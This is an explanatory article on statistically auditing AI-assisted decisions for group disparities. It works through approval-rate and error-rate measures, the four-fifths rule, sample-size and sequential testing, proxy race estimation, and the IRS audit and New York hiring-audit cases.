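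People are also generally worse at telling apart unfamiliar faces from ethnic groups other than their own. Suppose two checkers from the same group would each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches for faces from their own group and 30% for faces from another. The table uses these invented figures to show how often both would confirm a false match, depending on how closely their mistakes are related.

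| Who confirms the match | False matches confirmed, own group | False matches confirmed, other group |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 30% |
| Two people, unrelated mistakes | 1% | 9% |
| Two people, mistakes correlated at 0.5 | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| Two people, identical mistakes | 10% | 30% |

Because the rule needs only one checker to object, it protects people in both groups unless the checkers always make the same mistakes. But it may not protect them equally. If the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, far fewer people from the other group suffer a false confirmation, but they go from being three times as likely to suffer one to being nine times as likely.

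The two checkers are also unlikely to make unrelated mistakes. The system picks out faces because they look alike, so both checkers will tend to find the same false matches convincing. Both also know that the system has declared a match, and the London police officers Green described believed such matches far more often than they should have. An organisation could reduce the shared difficulty by testing checkers on faces from the groups they will see, and by including someone good at recognising faces from the relevant group.

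## How an aggregate audit finds a disparity

A reviewer who reads files one at a time, alone or with a colleague, never sees the agency's approval rates. An analyst with a year's decisions in a table can calculate them in minutes, though interpreting them takes much longer. The analyst chooses a decision and the groups to compare, records what happened to each applicant, picks a measure and tests whether chance could explain any difference between the groups. If it can't, the analyst splits the figures by relevant factors and looks for a cause the agency can act on.

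### What to count

An audit table should record each applicant's group, the AI's recommendation, the final decision, the date, the official's name and the facts that bear on eligibility. Many organisations lack data on group membership. Even with complete data, small choices about which rows to keep can hide a disparity. Suppose officials closed 100 of the 120 wrongly refused files as "incomplete" and the agency left incomplete files out of the table. Group B's approval rate would rise from 54% to 57% (1,080 of 1,900), and the gap would shrink by almost half. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* therefore recommends that auditors check how an organisation excluded records, merged categories and filled in missing values.

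It also compares two audits of companies that sell hiring software. HireVue hired a firm that read the documentation for one of its assessments and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not analyse data or test models. HireVue then misrepresented the result in a press release. Pymetrics gave its data and source code to researchers at Northeastern University, who examined seven models, some chosen at random, and received their funding before reporting any results. Both companies could say that an auditor had found their product met the legal standard, but only the second audit could have found a disparity that the company hadn't already written down.

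### Measures of disparity

The simplest measures compare approval rates. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each group that the agency approves, then:

$$\text{difference} = p_A - p_B, \qquad \text{impact ratio} = \frac{p_B}{p_A}$$

Other measures compare errors, so the analyst has to know who deserved approval:

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{qualified people refused}}{\text{all qualified people}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{unqualified people approved}}{\text{all unqualified people}}$$

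| Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 1,080 of 2,000 (54%) | Difference of 6 points, ratio of 0.90 |
| False negative rate | 0 of 4,800 (0%) | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | Difference of 10 points |
| False positive rate | 0 of 3,200 (0%) | 0 of 800 (0%) | No difference |

Statistical parity means that groups have equal approval rates, and equal opportunity means that they have equal false negative rates. Equalised odds requires both false negative and false positive rates to match, usually within some margin. *FairMon* (2026), a tool that charts fairness while a system is running, uses equalised odds.

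A process can do well on one measure of fairness and very badly on another. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained models to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They built one to predict high earnings equally often for men and women, and the two rates differed by only 0.4 points. But among people who did earn that much, its rates of correct predictions for men and women differed by 32 points. An ordinary model trained on the same data had a gap of 17 points in positive predictions, but less than 8 points in correct predictions among high earners.

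The EU AI Act warns against discriminatory impacts and unfair biases without specifying any metric, as Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*. Many auditors use approval rates because calculating them doesn't require judging who was qualified. The agency could calculate its false negative rates only by having someone judge a sample of the files again.

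### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from American guidelines on hiring. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The agency's ratio of 0.90 is well above this threshold. The ratio would not fall to 0.80 until the agency wrongly refused 240 qualified people in group B, twice as many as it does now.

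A significance test gives the opposite impression. The analyst calculates how much the gap would vary by chance if both groups had the same underlying approval rate, which is 58.8% for all applicants together, and divides the observed gap by this standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}} = \frac{0.06}{0.0123} \approx 4.9$$

Analysts usually call a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Chance would produce a gap of 4.9 standard errors or more in about one year in a million.

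The two results are compatible because the ratio measures how large the gap is, while the test measures how hard it is to explain by chance. From the year's data, the analyst can be 95% confident that the underlying ratio lies between 0.86 and 0.94. The disparity is real but smaller than the four-fifths rule is meant to catch. In a small office, the ratio can fail the rule even though the test finds no significant gap. If the office approves 24 of 40 applicants in group A and 4 of 10 in group B, the ratio is 0.67, which fails the rule, but the gap is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

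Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. An auditor who reports only whether the ratio is above 0.80 therefore leaves out half of the rule. Whether the agency's gap is practically significant is a matter of judgement, but 120 wrongful refusals a year seems like a lot.

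The ratio also depends heavily on the overall approval rate. A six-point gap gives a ratio of 0.94 if the two groups' rates are 96% and 90%, but 0.40 if they are 10% and 4%. Some researchers turn the rule into a maximum difference of 20 percentage points, which is equivalent only when the favoured group's approval rate is 100%.

The rule's legal standing in the United States is weakening. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' framework conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. According to another law firm, Husch Blackwell, former equal employment officials replied that the Justice Department had relied on a concurring opinion that only one Supreme Court justice signed. Law360's *EEOC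 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House its own proposal to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Auditors can still use four-fifths as a rule of thumb, and New York City's audit law for hiring tools also relies on impact ratios.

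### How many decisions an audit needs

The gap stands out after a full year because the agency has made 10,000 decisions. To find out how soon an audit could detect it, the analyst calculates statistical power, the chance that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. The usual target is 80%, or four times in five. When there are four applicants in group A for each one in group B, the number needed from group B is:

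$$n_B = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[\,p_B(1-p_B) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_A(1-p_A)\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.3084}{0.0036} \approx 672$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The agency needs 672 decisions from group B and four times as many from group A, or about 3,360 in total, which it makes in four months. An agency that makes 500 decisions a year would need nearly seven years, and would probably have replaced the AI system by then.

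| Decisions | From group B | Chance of detecting a 6-point gap | Chance of detecting a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 19% | 8% |
| 833 (one month) | 167 | 29% | 11% |
| 3,360 (four months) | 672 | 80% | 29% |
| 10,000 (one year) | 2,000 | over 99% | 68% |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many decisions, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Extra decisions from group A help very little. Even with an unlimited number of them, the agency would need about 540 from group B.

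An agency that makes few decisions should therefore be careful about reporting that it found no significant disparity. Even with the bias in this example, the agency that makes 500 decisions a year would get that result in four years out of five.

Comparing error rates can reveal the same bias with far fewer decisions. If slips and bias together make the agency wrongly refuse 15% of qualified people in group B and 5% in group A, as in the earlier example, the analyst needs about 900 decisions instead of 3,360, because the gap is larger and natural variation in who qualifies no longer obscures it. In experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, however, comparing correct predictions usually took more data than comparing positive ones. They attributed this to having fewer cases, since only people who truly had high incomes counted. The agency would also have to pay for 900 careful second judgements,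 while approval rates cost almost nothing to calculate.

### Tolerating a small gap

So far the test has compared the gap with zero, but a regulator may tolerate a small gap. Pitsiorlas and colleagues set a tolerance of five points and looked for evidence that a model exceeded it. After a full year, the agency's six-point gap is less than one standard error above that limit. An 80% chance of detecting the violation would require about 95,000 decisions, or nine and a half years of data, even with a one-sided test. An agency whose true gap is close to the limit may never get a clear result.

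The audits drew cases one at a time, up to 4,000, and stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough for a verdict. An audit declared a violation when the best explanation with a gap above five points made the data at least 16 times as likely as the best explanation with a smaller gap did. When a model's gap was 17 points, the audits took around 200 cases on average and were always right. When the gap was 9 points, they took about 2,400 on average, and more than a quarter ended without a verdict.

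When the gap in correct predictions was about 8 points, the early-stopping method reached no verdict at least 70% of the time. A fixed test on all 3,362 available cases was always right, but this comparison unfairly favors the fixed test because the researchers had used the same cases to define the right answer.

The audits of positive predictions needed fewer cases when the auditor could see the model's internal scores as well as its yes-or-no answers. For one model, the average fell from 2,349 cases to 708. But an auditor who uses the scores is testing for equal average scores, which is slightly different from testing for equal approval rates.

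### Checking every month

An agency that audits once a year could miss a new bias for months, so it may prefer to check the figures as they come in. But each test carries a 5% risk of a false alarm. A perfectly fair agency that tested each month's decisions separately would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it instead retested all its decisions so far every month, which statisticians call peeking, the chance would be about 21% in a year and would keep rising for as long as the testing went on.

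One solution is to make each test stricter than the last, for instance by halving the significance level every month. The total risk then stays below 5%, but by the twelfth month the level is about 0.001%, so a bias that begins late in the year is very hard to detect.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a better one. They imagine a sceptic who starts with £1 and bets that the system is unfair. Each round compares one decision from group A with one from group B, writing 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The sceptic's wealth K then changes like this:

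$$K_t = K_{t-1} \times \left[1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t^A - Y_t^B)\right]$$

The sceptic must choose the stake, λ, before seeing the decisions. It is the share of their wealth that they bet. With a stake of 0.12, their wealth grows by 12% if the agency approves the person from group A and refuses the one from group B, shrinks by 12% if the opposite happens, and stays the same if both people get the same answer. If both groups have the same approval rate, wins and losses are equally likely, so the sceptic cannot make money on average. A player in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. The auditor can therefore check the sceptic's wealth after every decision and declare the system unfair if that wealth reaches £20, with no more than a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm.

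At the agency, a stake of 0.12 is about the best possible, and with it the sceptic would reach £20 after roughly 820 pairs on average, or five months. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts it according to earlier results, which takes somewhat longer. Their method can also average several group A decisions for each one from group B, which would shorten the audit because the agency has four times as many group A decisions.

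On data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance, repeating ordinary tests without correction produced far too many false alarms. The betting method kept false alarms within its guaranteed rate and almost always detected unfairness faster than corrected tests with the same false-alarm rate. It also worked when an unfair model replaced a fair one partway through. However, it may miss a gap that opens and then closes again.

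If the audit has to end before the wealth reaches £20, the method allows a final random draw, so a sceptic with £10 has a 50% chance of a verdict of "unfair". This is statistically sound, but an agency might find it hard to defend to a tribunal. The agency could leave out the draw and accept slightly less statistical power.

Organisations that buy monitoring software should ask what its error rate covers. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors that are probably correct at any given step from monitors that are probably correct at all steps of a run together. Only the second kind protects an agency that monitors continuously.

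Other monitors look for a change. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing models that predict patients' health risks, measures the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. It does this for successive windows of 1,200 patients and keeps a running total:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + (S_t - \mu_0) - 0.005\right)$$

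Here S is the latest gap, μ₀ is the average gap during a baseline period, and half a point is the allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when C reaches the threshold of 0.15, or 15 points. If the gap widened by three points, C would grow by 2.5 points per window, and the alarm would sound after six windows. A lower threshold would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms, so *KAISEN* reports both the delay and the average time between false alarms.

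This kind of monitor would not help the invented agency if the bias was there from the start, because the baseline would already include the six-point gap.

### Small groups and combinations of characteristics

Bias can affect people with a combination of characteristics, such as older women in group B, more than people with any one of them. But the groups shrink quickly as an analyst combines characteristics. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how badly a process must treat a small group before anyone can show a disparity. If the process refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least 9 people in a group of 10. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, even refusing everyone in a group shows a disparity only if the group has at least 35 members, because a fair process would refuse 35 people in a row about 2.5% of the time,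 and everyone in a smaller group more often.

The researchers use an ordinary significance test when each answer went to at least 30 people from the group and at least 30 from outside it. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the approval rates and updates it with the data. They compared this approach with a fixed limit of ten points on data about criminal defendants and incomes, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group of defendants, the fixed limit signalled a violation in about half the splits, while the test never found enough evidence for one. In a large group in the income data, the test found a clear disparity that was too small for the fixed limit to signal.

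An earlier method multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, so that small groups aren't constantly flagged. At the agency, group B's six-point gap would count as 1.2. A 30-point gap in a group of 40 people would count as only 0.12, even though those 40 people are treated far worse than group B.

A significance test can also miss bias against small groups. For a group of 40, the agency would have to refuse about 24 people, or 60%, before the test flagged a difference from its overall refusal rate of 41%. A milder bias would go unnoticed, and reporting "no violation" would falsely reassure those applicants. It would be more honest to publish the range of gaps that fits the data, which would be very wide for a group this small. Combining several years of decisions also helps, if the process hasn't changed.

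Testing many groups makes false alarms a problem again. If a fair agency tested 40 separate groups at the 5% level, it would expect two false alarms and have an 87% chance of at least one. An agency could also test many measures and publish only the flattering results, which is why Ferrara and colleagues urge auditors to report everything they tested.

### From a disparity to its cause

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the analyst has to consider explanations other than bias. If eligibility depends on having a low income and people in group B have higher incomes, the agency should approve a smaller share of them. The analyst can check this by comparing the groups' approval rates within each income band. Researchers call equal rates within bands conditional statistical parity. Each comparison uses fewer decisions, so it has less statistical power. With five equal bands, each would contain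 400 decisions from group B, and a test in any one band would detect a six-point gap only about 58% of the time. Splitting the data can also reverse a gap, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

An audit's result depends heavily on which factors the analyst allows as explanations for a gap. Suppose the AI marks down applicants from a postcode where most people are from group B. If the analyst compares applicants only with others from the same postcode, the gap will disappear, even though marking down that postcode is what caused it. Statistical tests can't show whether a factor is a legitimate reason for refusal, so someone has to decide.

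*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a method for auditing systems that rank people by a secret formula. The method removes whatever the legitimate factors can explain from both the ranking and group membership, then tests whether the remainders are related. If they are, people who are alike on those factors probably rank differently depending on their group.

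Equal approval rates can also conceal unequal treatment. An AI might give people in group B extra credit for one feature and take off the same amount for another, so that approval rates stay equal while individuals gain or lose unfairly. Ferrara proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a second model to predict people's groups from those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. That conclusion seems too strong when an agency uses legitimate criteria. If one group earns less on average, income will contribute differently to decisions about its members, even under a rule that everybody accepts.

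### Auditing the officials as well as the AI

The agency can narrow down the cause further by comparing the AI's recommendations with the officials' final decisions. Three quite different problems could produce the same approval rates of 60% and 54%:

| What happens | AI recommends approval, group A / group B | Officials approve, group A / group B |
|---|---|---|
| Officials follow a biased AI | 60% / 54% | 60% / 54% |
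| Biased officials override a fair AI | 60% / 60% | 60% / 54% |
| Officials correct half the errors of a more biased AI | 60% / 48% | 60% / 54% |

In the middle row, the problem lies with the officials, so an audit of the AI alone would miss it. An audit of final decisions alone would find the gap in every row, but the agency still wouldn't know what to fix. If the agency in the bottom row told its officials to stop overriding the AI, the number of wrongful refusals would double.

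*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows why fairness in the AI may not carry over to the decisions. Its model describes an official who wants to be accurate but wrongly believes that one group is better qualified. Suppose the groups are equal, but the official thinks group A scores 10 points higher. An AI that ignores group membership reports that applicants with a certain file score 60 on average. The official accepts this but still assumes that an applicant with that file will score 65 if from group A and 55 if from group B. The AI has corrected the official's view of applicants in general but given the official no reason to revise the assumed difference between the groups.

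If the AI instead gives a separate average for each group, the official sees 60 both times and starts to revise the belief. In the simplest version of the model, the average gap in the official's judgements becomes:

$$\text{gap} = (1-w)\,\delta + w\,\Delta, \qquad w = \frac{\tfrac{n}{2}\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tfrac{n}{2}\tau^2}$$

Here δ is the gap the official believes exists and Δ is the true gap. The weight w rises with the number of past cases behind the AI's figures (n) and with the official's uncertainty about each group (τ²), and falls with the scatter in individual results (σ²). If w is 0.75, the 10-point gap shrinks to 2.5. So when a biased person makes the decision, removing group membership from the AI can leave a larger gap, even though it guarantees equal treatment of otherwise identical people when the AI decides alone.

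The argument holds only if the official is willing to learn and the AI's data is accurate. It fails if the official dislikes group B or the AI learned from biased decisions.

In an experiment whose results they call preliminary, Gillis and colleagues also asked 1,241 people online to predict how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for similar people. Some saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw separate averages for each sex. Women had done better on the test. With combined averages, participants predicted that women would do worse overall, and with separate averages the predicted difference was close to zero.

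This fits the model's prediction, but the cause differs somewhat from the one in the model. Participants who saw combined averages did not rate women lower than men of similar age and education. They seem to have misjudged how education and age related to women's scores. They were also estimating test results rather than deciding whether to approve anyone.

The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment fits the model only partly. Its fair AI left German professionals' bias against Italians in place, but its generic AI, which did use nationality, left Italians worse off. Adding group membership to an AI is therefore not a general remedy, and in many settings it would be illegal. An agency that responds to an audit by removing group membership from its AI should repeat the audit on its officials' final decisions, because the gap may remain.

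## When group figures mislead

A gap like the agency's, between 60% and 54%, can arise without any bias, and bias can be present even when the figures are equal. Critics of aggregate audits make several versions of this argument. Most of these arguments have a good answer, but it usually requires data that the agency would have to collect.

### Simpson's paradox

Suppose the agency runs a generous scheme, which approves 70% of applicants, and a strict one, which approves 30%. It treats the two groups identically within each scheme, but a larger share of group B applies to the strict one.

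| Scheme | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 4,200 of 6,000 (70%) | 840 of 1,200 (70%) |
| Strict | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Both together | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 1,080 of 2,000 (54%) |

The totals match those the audit found. If the agency instead approved 72% of group B in the generous scheme and 32% in the strict one, group B would have a higher approval rate than group A in both schemes but a lower one overall, at 56%, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

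The best-known real case comes from the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate programmes admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants for autumn 1973. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the figures department by department in *Science* in 1975 and found a small overall bias in favour of women. The pooled figures favoured men because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. One large department admitted 62% of men and 82% of women, and another admitted 6% of men and 7% of women. Together, the two departments admitted 45% of men and 25% of women, because most of the men had applied to the first and most of the women to the second.

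So the analyst should compare people who applied for the same thing. But splitting the figures by scheme would hide the bias if officials had steered people in group B towards the strict one. The Berkeley researchers thought women's upbringing and schooling had pushed them towards crowded, poorly funded fields, which would be unfair but not caused by an admissions committee. An auditor who splits the figures should also publish the overall gap and find out whether applicants or officials chose the scheme.

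### Success rates and different spreads of risk

An analyst can also compare outcomes among the people approved from each group. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, the borrowers it accepts from that group should repay more often. The economist Gary Becker proposed this comparison, known as an outcome test. It can mislead when the groups have different spreads of risk, a problem researchers call infra-marginality.

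Suppose the agency gives grants to small businesses and can judge each applicant's chance of success accurately.

| Minimum chance of success required | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Success rates, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | Half have a 90% chance, half have 60% | All have a 60% chance | 75% / 60% |
| 50% for group A, 70% for group B | Half have a 90% chance, half have 60% | All have a 75% chance | 75% / 75% |

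In the first row the agency is fair, but the outcome test suggests that it favors group B. In the second row the agency refuses group B applicants with a 60% chance of success and approves group A applicants with the same chance, yet the test detects no bias. Each group's success rate includes people far above the minimum, who would get a grant under either rule. Only applicants near the minimum can reveal whether the minimum differs between groups.

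One reply is to estimate the minimum suspicion at which police search a driver, as Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel did in 2017 with a statistical model of 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They concluded that police needed less suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers than white ones. This result depends partly on the model's assumptions about how risk is spread within each group.

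Error rates have a similar weakness. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica showed in 2016 that the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both were right, and a tool generally can't achieve both kinds of equality when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Narayanan would use such measures to diagnose possible discrimination, never as targets for a system. It seems right to treat a gap in success rates the same way.

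### Outcomes that only approved people have

The agency can find out what happened to the applicants it approved, but not what would have happened to those it refused. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. All 120 of the agency's mistakes are refusals, so an audit of outcomes, which could follow up only the 5,880 approved applicants, would find no errors in either group.

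Differences between officials can provide some of the missing information, as long as the agency assigns files at random. The figures below are invented and are given per 100 files that an official receives from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict official | Approves 50, of whom 46 succeed | Approves 50, of whom 47 succeed |
| Lenient official | Approves 70, of whom 56 succeed | Approves 70, of whom 62 succeed |
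| The 20 extra approvals | 10 succeed (50%) | 15 succeed (75%) |

If the lenient official approves everyone the strict one would, the strict official turns away the 20 extra people. In group B, 75% of them would have succeeded, compared with 50% in group A, which suggests that the strict official demands more from group B. This comparison also helps with infra-marginality, because the extra people are fairly close to the minimum.

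It still gives no information about the 30 people whom even the lenient official refuses. To learn about them, the agency would have to approve a few at random or pay someone to judge their files again. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does something similar when it examines a random sample of tax returns for research, in addition to those it finds suspicious.

### When correct answers are scarce

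For many decisions, such as whether an applicant has "good character", no later event shows who was right. The agency then needs experts to supply the correct answers, and experts are expensive. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, give the example of medicine, where hospitals reserve expert panels for a few clinical studies. The majority opinion of ordinary officials is a cheaper but poor substitute, because officials may share the bias the analyst wants to measure.

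One method gets more out of a small number of expert judgments. The analyst trains a model to imitate one official's past decisions. Models tend to copy any bias in the decisions they learn from, which is normally a defect but is useful here. Since training can add bias of its own, the analyst also adjusts the model so that its departures from the official's decisions don't favour either group. The model then decides the files that the experts have judged, which the official need not have seen, and the analyst compares its errors between groups.

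Suppose the experts' files include 100 qualified people from group A and 60 from group B, and the model of one official refuses 10 from group A and 12 from group B. The official's estimated false negative rates are then 10% for group A and 20% for group B. With so few files, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points. That margin doesn't include any errors the model makes in imitating the official.

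Dong and colleagues found that their method did at least as well as the alternatives across several kinds of data and bias. But it can only copy what the records contain. An official who reacts badly to an accent in interviews may appear fair if the model uses only data from forms. The experts' answers are correct only by the standards of whoever chose the experts, so an agency should say whose standards it used.

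### Guessing group membership from names and places

Auditors can't start without knowing who belongs to which group, and often that information hasn't been collected. American lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages. US regulators have therefore estimated race, most prominently in a series of cases against car lenders that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname, *s*, with the area where they live, *g*. With only two groups, the probability that someone belongs to group B is:

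$$P(B \mid s,g) = \frac{P(B \mid s)\,P(g \mid B)}{P(A \mid s)\,P(g \mid A) + P(B \mid s)\,P(g \mid B)}$$

Suppose 20% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the other 80% to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3% of everyone in group B and 1% of everyone in group A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then (0.2 × 0.03) / (0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.01), or 43%. The formula assumes that, within a group, surname is unrelated to where people live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this is often wrong, for instance because relatives live near each other.

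Many analysts then put each person in a single group. Suppose the agency's analyst labels 500 people from group B as group A, and 500 from group A as group B. The labels are right for 90% of applicants, which sounds good. But a quarter of the people labelled B are really from group A, so the two sets of people look more alike than the groups are. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets approved, then:

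$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (q_A + q_B - 1)$$

Here *q* is the share of labels that are correct, 94% for A and 75% for B. The six-point gap shrinks to 4.1 points, and the analyst needs about twice as many decisions to detect it.

The mistakes are probably related to approval, though. Mislabelled people from group A tend to live in areas where most people are from group B. If those areas are poorer and the agency approves only 50% of the mislabelled people from group A, but 60% of the mislabelled people from group B, the measured gap grows to 9.1 points. Xin and colleagues found both kinds of distortion when they linked North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race, to car insurance prices in their postal areas. They also cite earlier mortgage studies, some in which using estimated race exaggerated the racial gap and others in which it reduced the gap. An analyst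 who has only estimated labels can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) finds that the standard method generally understates disparities, and develops a correction. The correction assumes that surnames make no difference to outcomes among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded ways. That is plausible for the paper's own example, a tax deduction for mortgage interest, but much less plausible in hiring, where a recruiter may discriminate against applicants because of their surnames.

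### The racial gap in US tax audits

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

The published figure is a range because race was estimated, and a small example shows how such a range can arise. Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black, and the tax authority examines 3% of returns in the first and 1.5% in the second. At one extreme, race could make no difference within each neighbourhood. Black taxpayers would then face an average rate of 2.7% and others 1.8%, a ratio of 1.5. At the other extreme, each race could face the same rate in both neighbourhoods, so that the neighbourhoods differ only because of their racial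 mix. The rates would then have to be 3.5% for Black taxpayers and 1% for others, a ratio of 3.5. If being Black and living in the mostly Black neighbourhood both raise the rate, the true ratio is between 1.5 and 3.5. The published range rests on similar reasoning, and even its lower end is a very large disparity.

Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*, Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but 43% of those the IRS audited, so the IRS audited their claims at about 2.8 times the rate for other claimants.

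Elzayn and colleagues traced the racial gap in audit rates largely to an IRS policy of prioritizing overclaimed refundable credits over other kinds of underpayment. They calculated that if the IRS audited the same number of Earned Income Tax Credit claimants but chose them by total unpaid tax, it would audit a smaller share of Black taxpayers and detect more underpayment, although each audit would cost more. Estimated race was good enough here because the gap was very large, but it would be a much weaker basis for a finding about a gap of six percentage points.

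### Approvals or refusals

Accurate figures can still mislead readers. Hsee and Li told 448 Americans about a school principal who hired half of a group of applicants. Women made up 20% of the applicants and were as well qualified as the men. Some participants learned that 20% of those hired were women, and others that 20% of those rejected were women. Either figure implies the other, and together they show that the principal hired men and women at the same rate.

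Participants rated the principal's decisions on a scale where 5 meant no discrimination, higher numbers meant discrimination against women, and lower numbers meant discrimination against men. Those who saw the hires gave an average of 5.6, while those who saw the rejections gave 4.5. People overlooked the other half of the outcome, and they also seem to judge the figure they see against an even split. When the researchers asked another sample for the ideal share of women, the median answer was 50%, although only a fifth of the applicants were women.

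The effect also appeared when there was real discrimination. In an experiment about layoffs, a minority made up 30% of the candidates but only 10% of those the company accepted and 50% of those it rejected. Participants rated the discrimination at 8.1 if they saw the 10% figure and 6.6 if they saw the 50% figure.

The agency could truthfully report that 82% of its approvals went to group A, which sounds like bias against group B, or that 78% of its refusals did, which sounds like bias against group A. Neither figure shows the gap between the groups' approval rates, which were 60% for A and 54% for B. Reporting those rates avoids the problem because readers don't need to know how many people in each group applied.

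### New York's bias audit law

A legally required audit can still provide very little information. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

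The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two. The ratios compare the share of each group selected or, if the tool scores candidates, the share scoring above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the tool. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

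In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Employers may rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit can contain little or no data about the employer that publishes it. Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one used a random-number generator to produce the applicants' scores.

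In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing people belonged to one group. For a group with *a* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* people missing, the true selection rate would lie between:

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. If another 20 applicants didn't state their sex and were all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00, depending on how many of them were selected. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead divided the missing people among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the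 figure fell to 28%.

Few employers published anything. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. The employer decides whether a tool meets this test, and outsiders can't check, so an employer can avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters make up their own minds. This exempts some of the tools that most need an audit, given how readily people copied a biased AI in the American hiring experiment. Leaving the decision to employers also makes the published ratios hard to trust as a sample, because employers with bad results have good reasons not to publish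 them.

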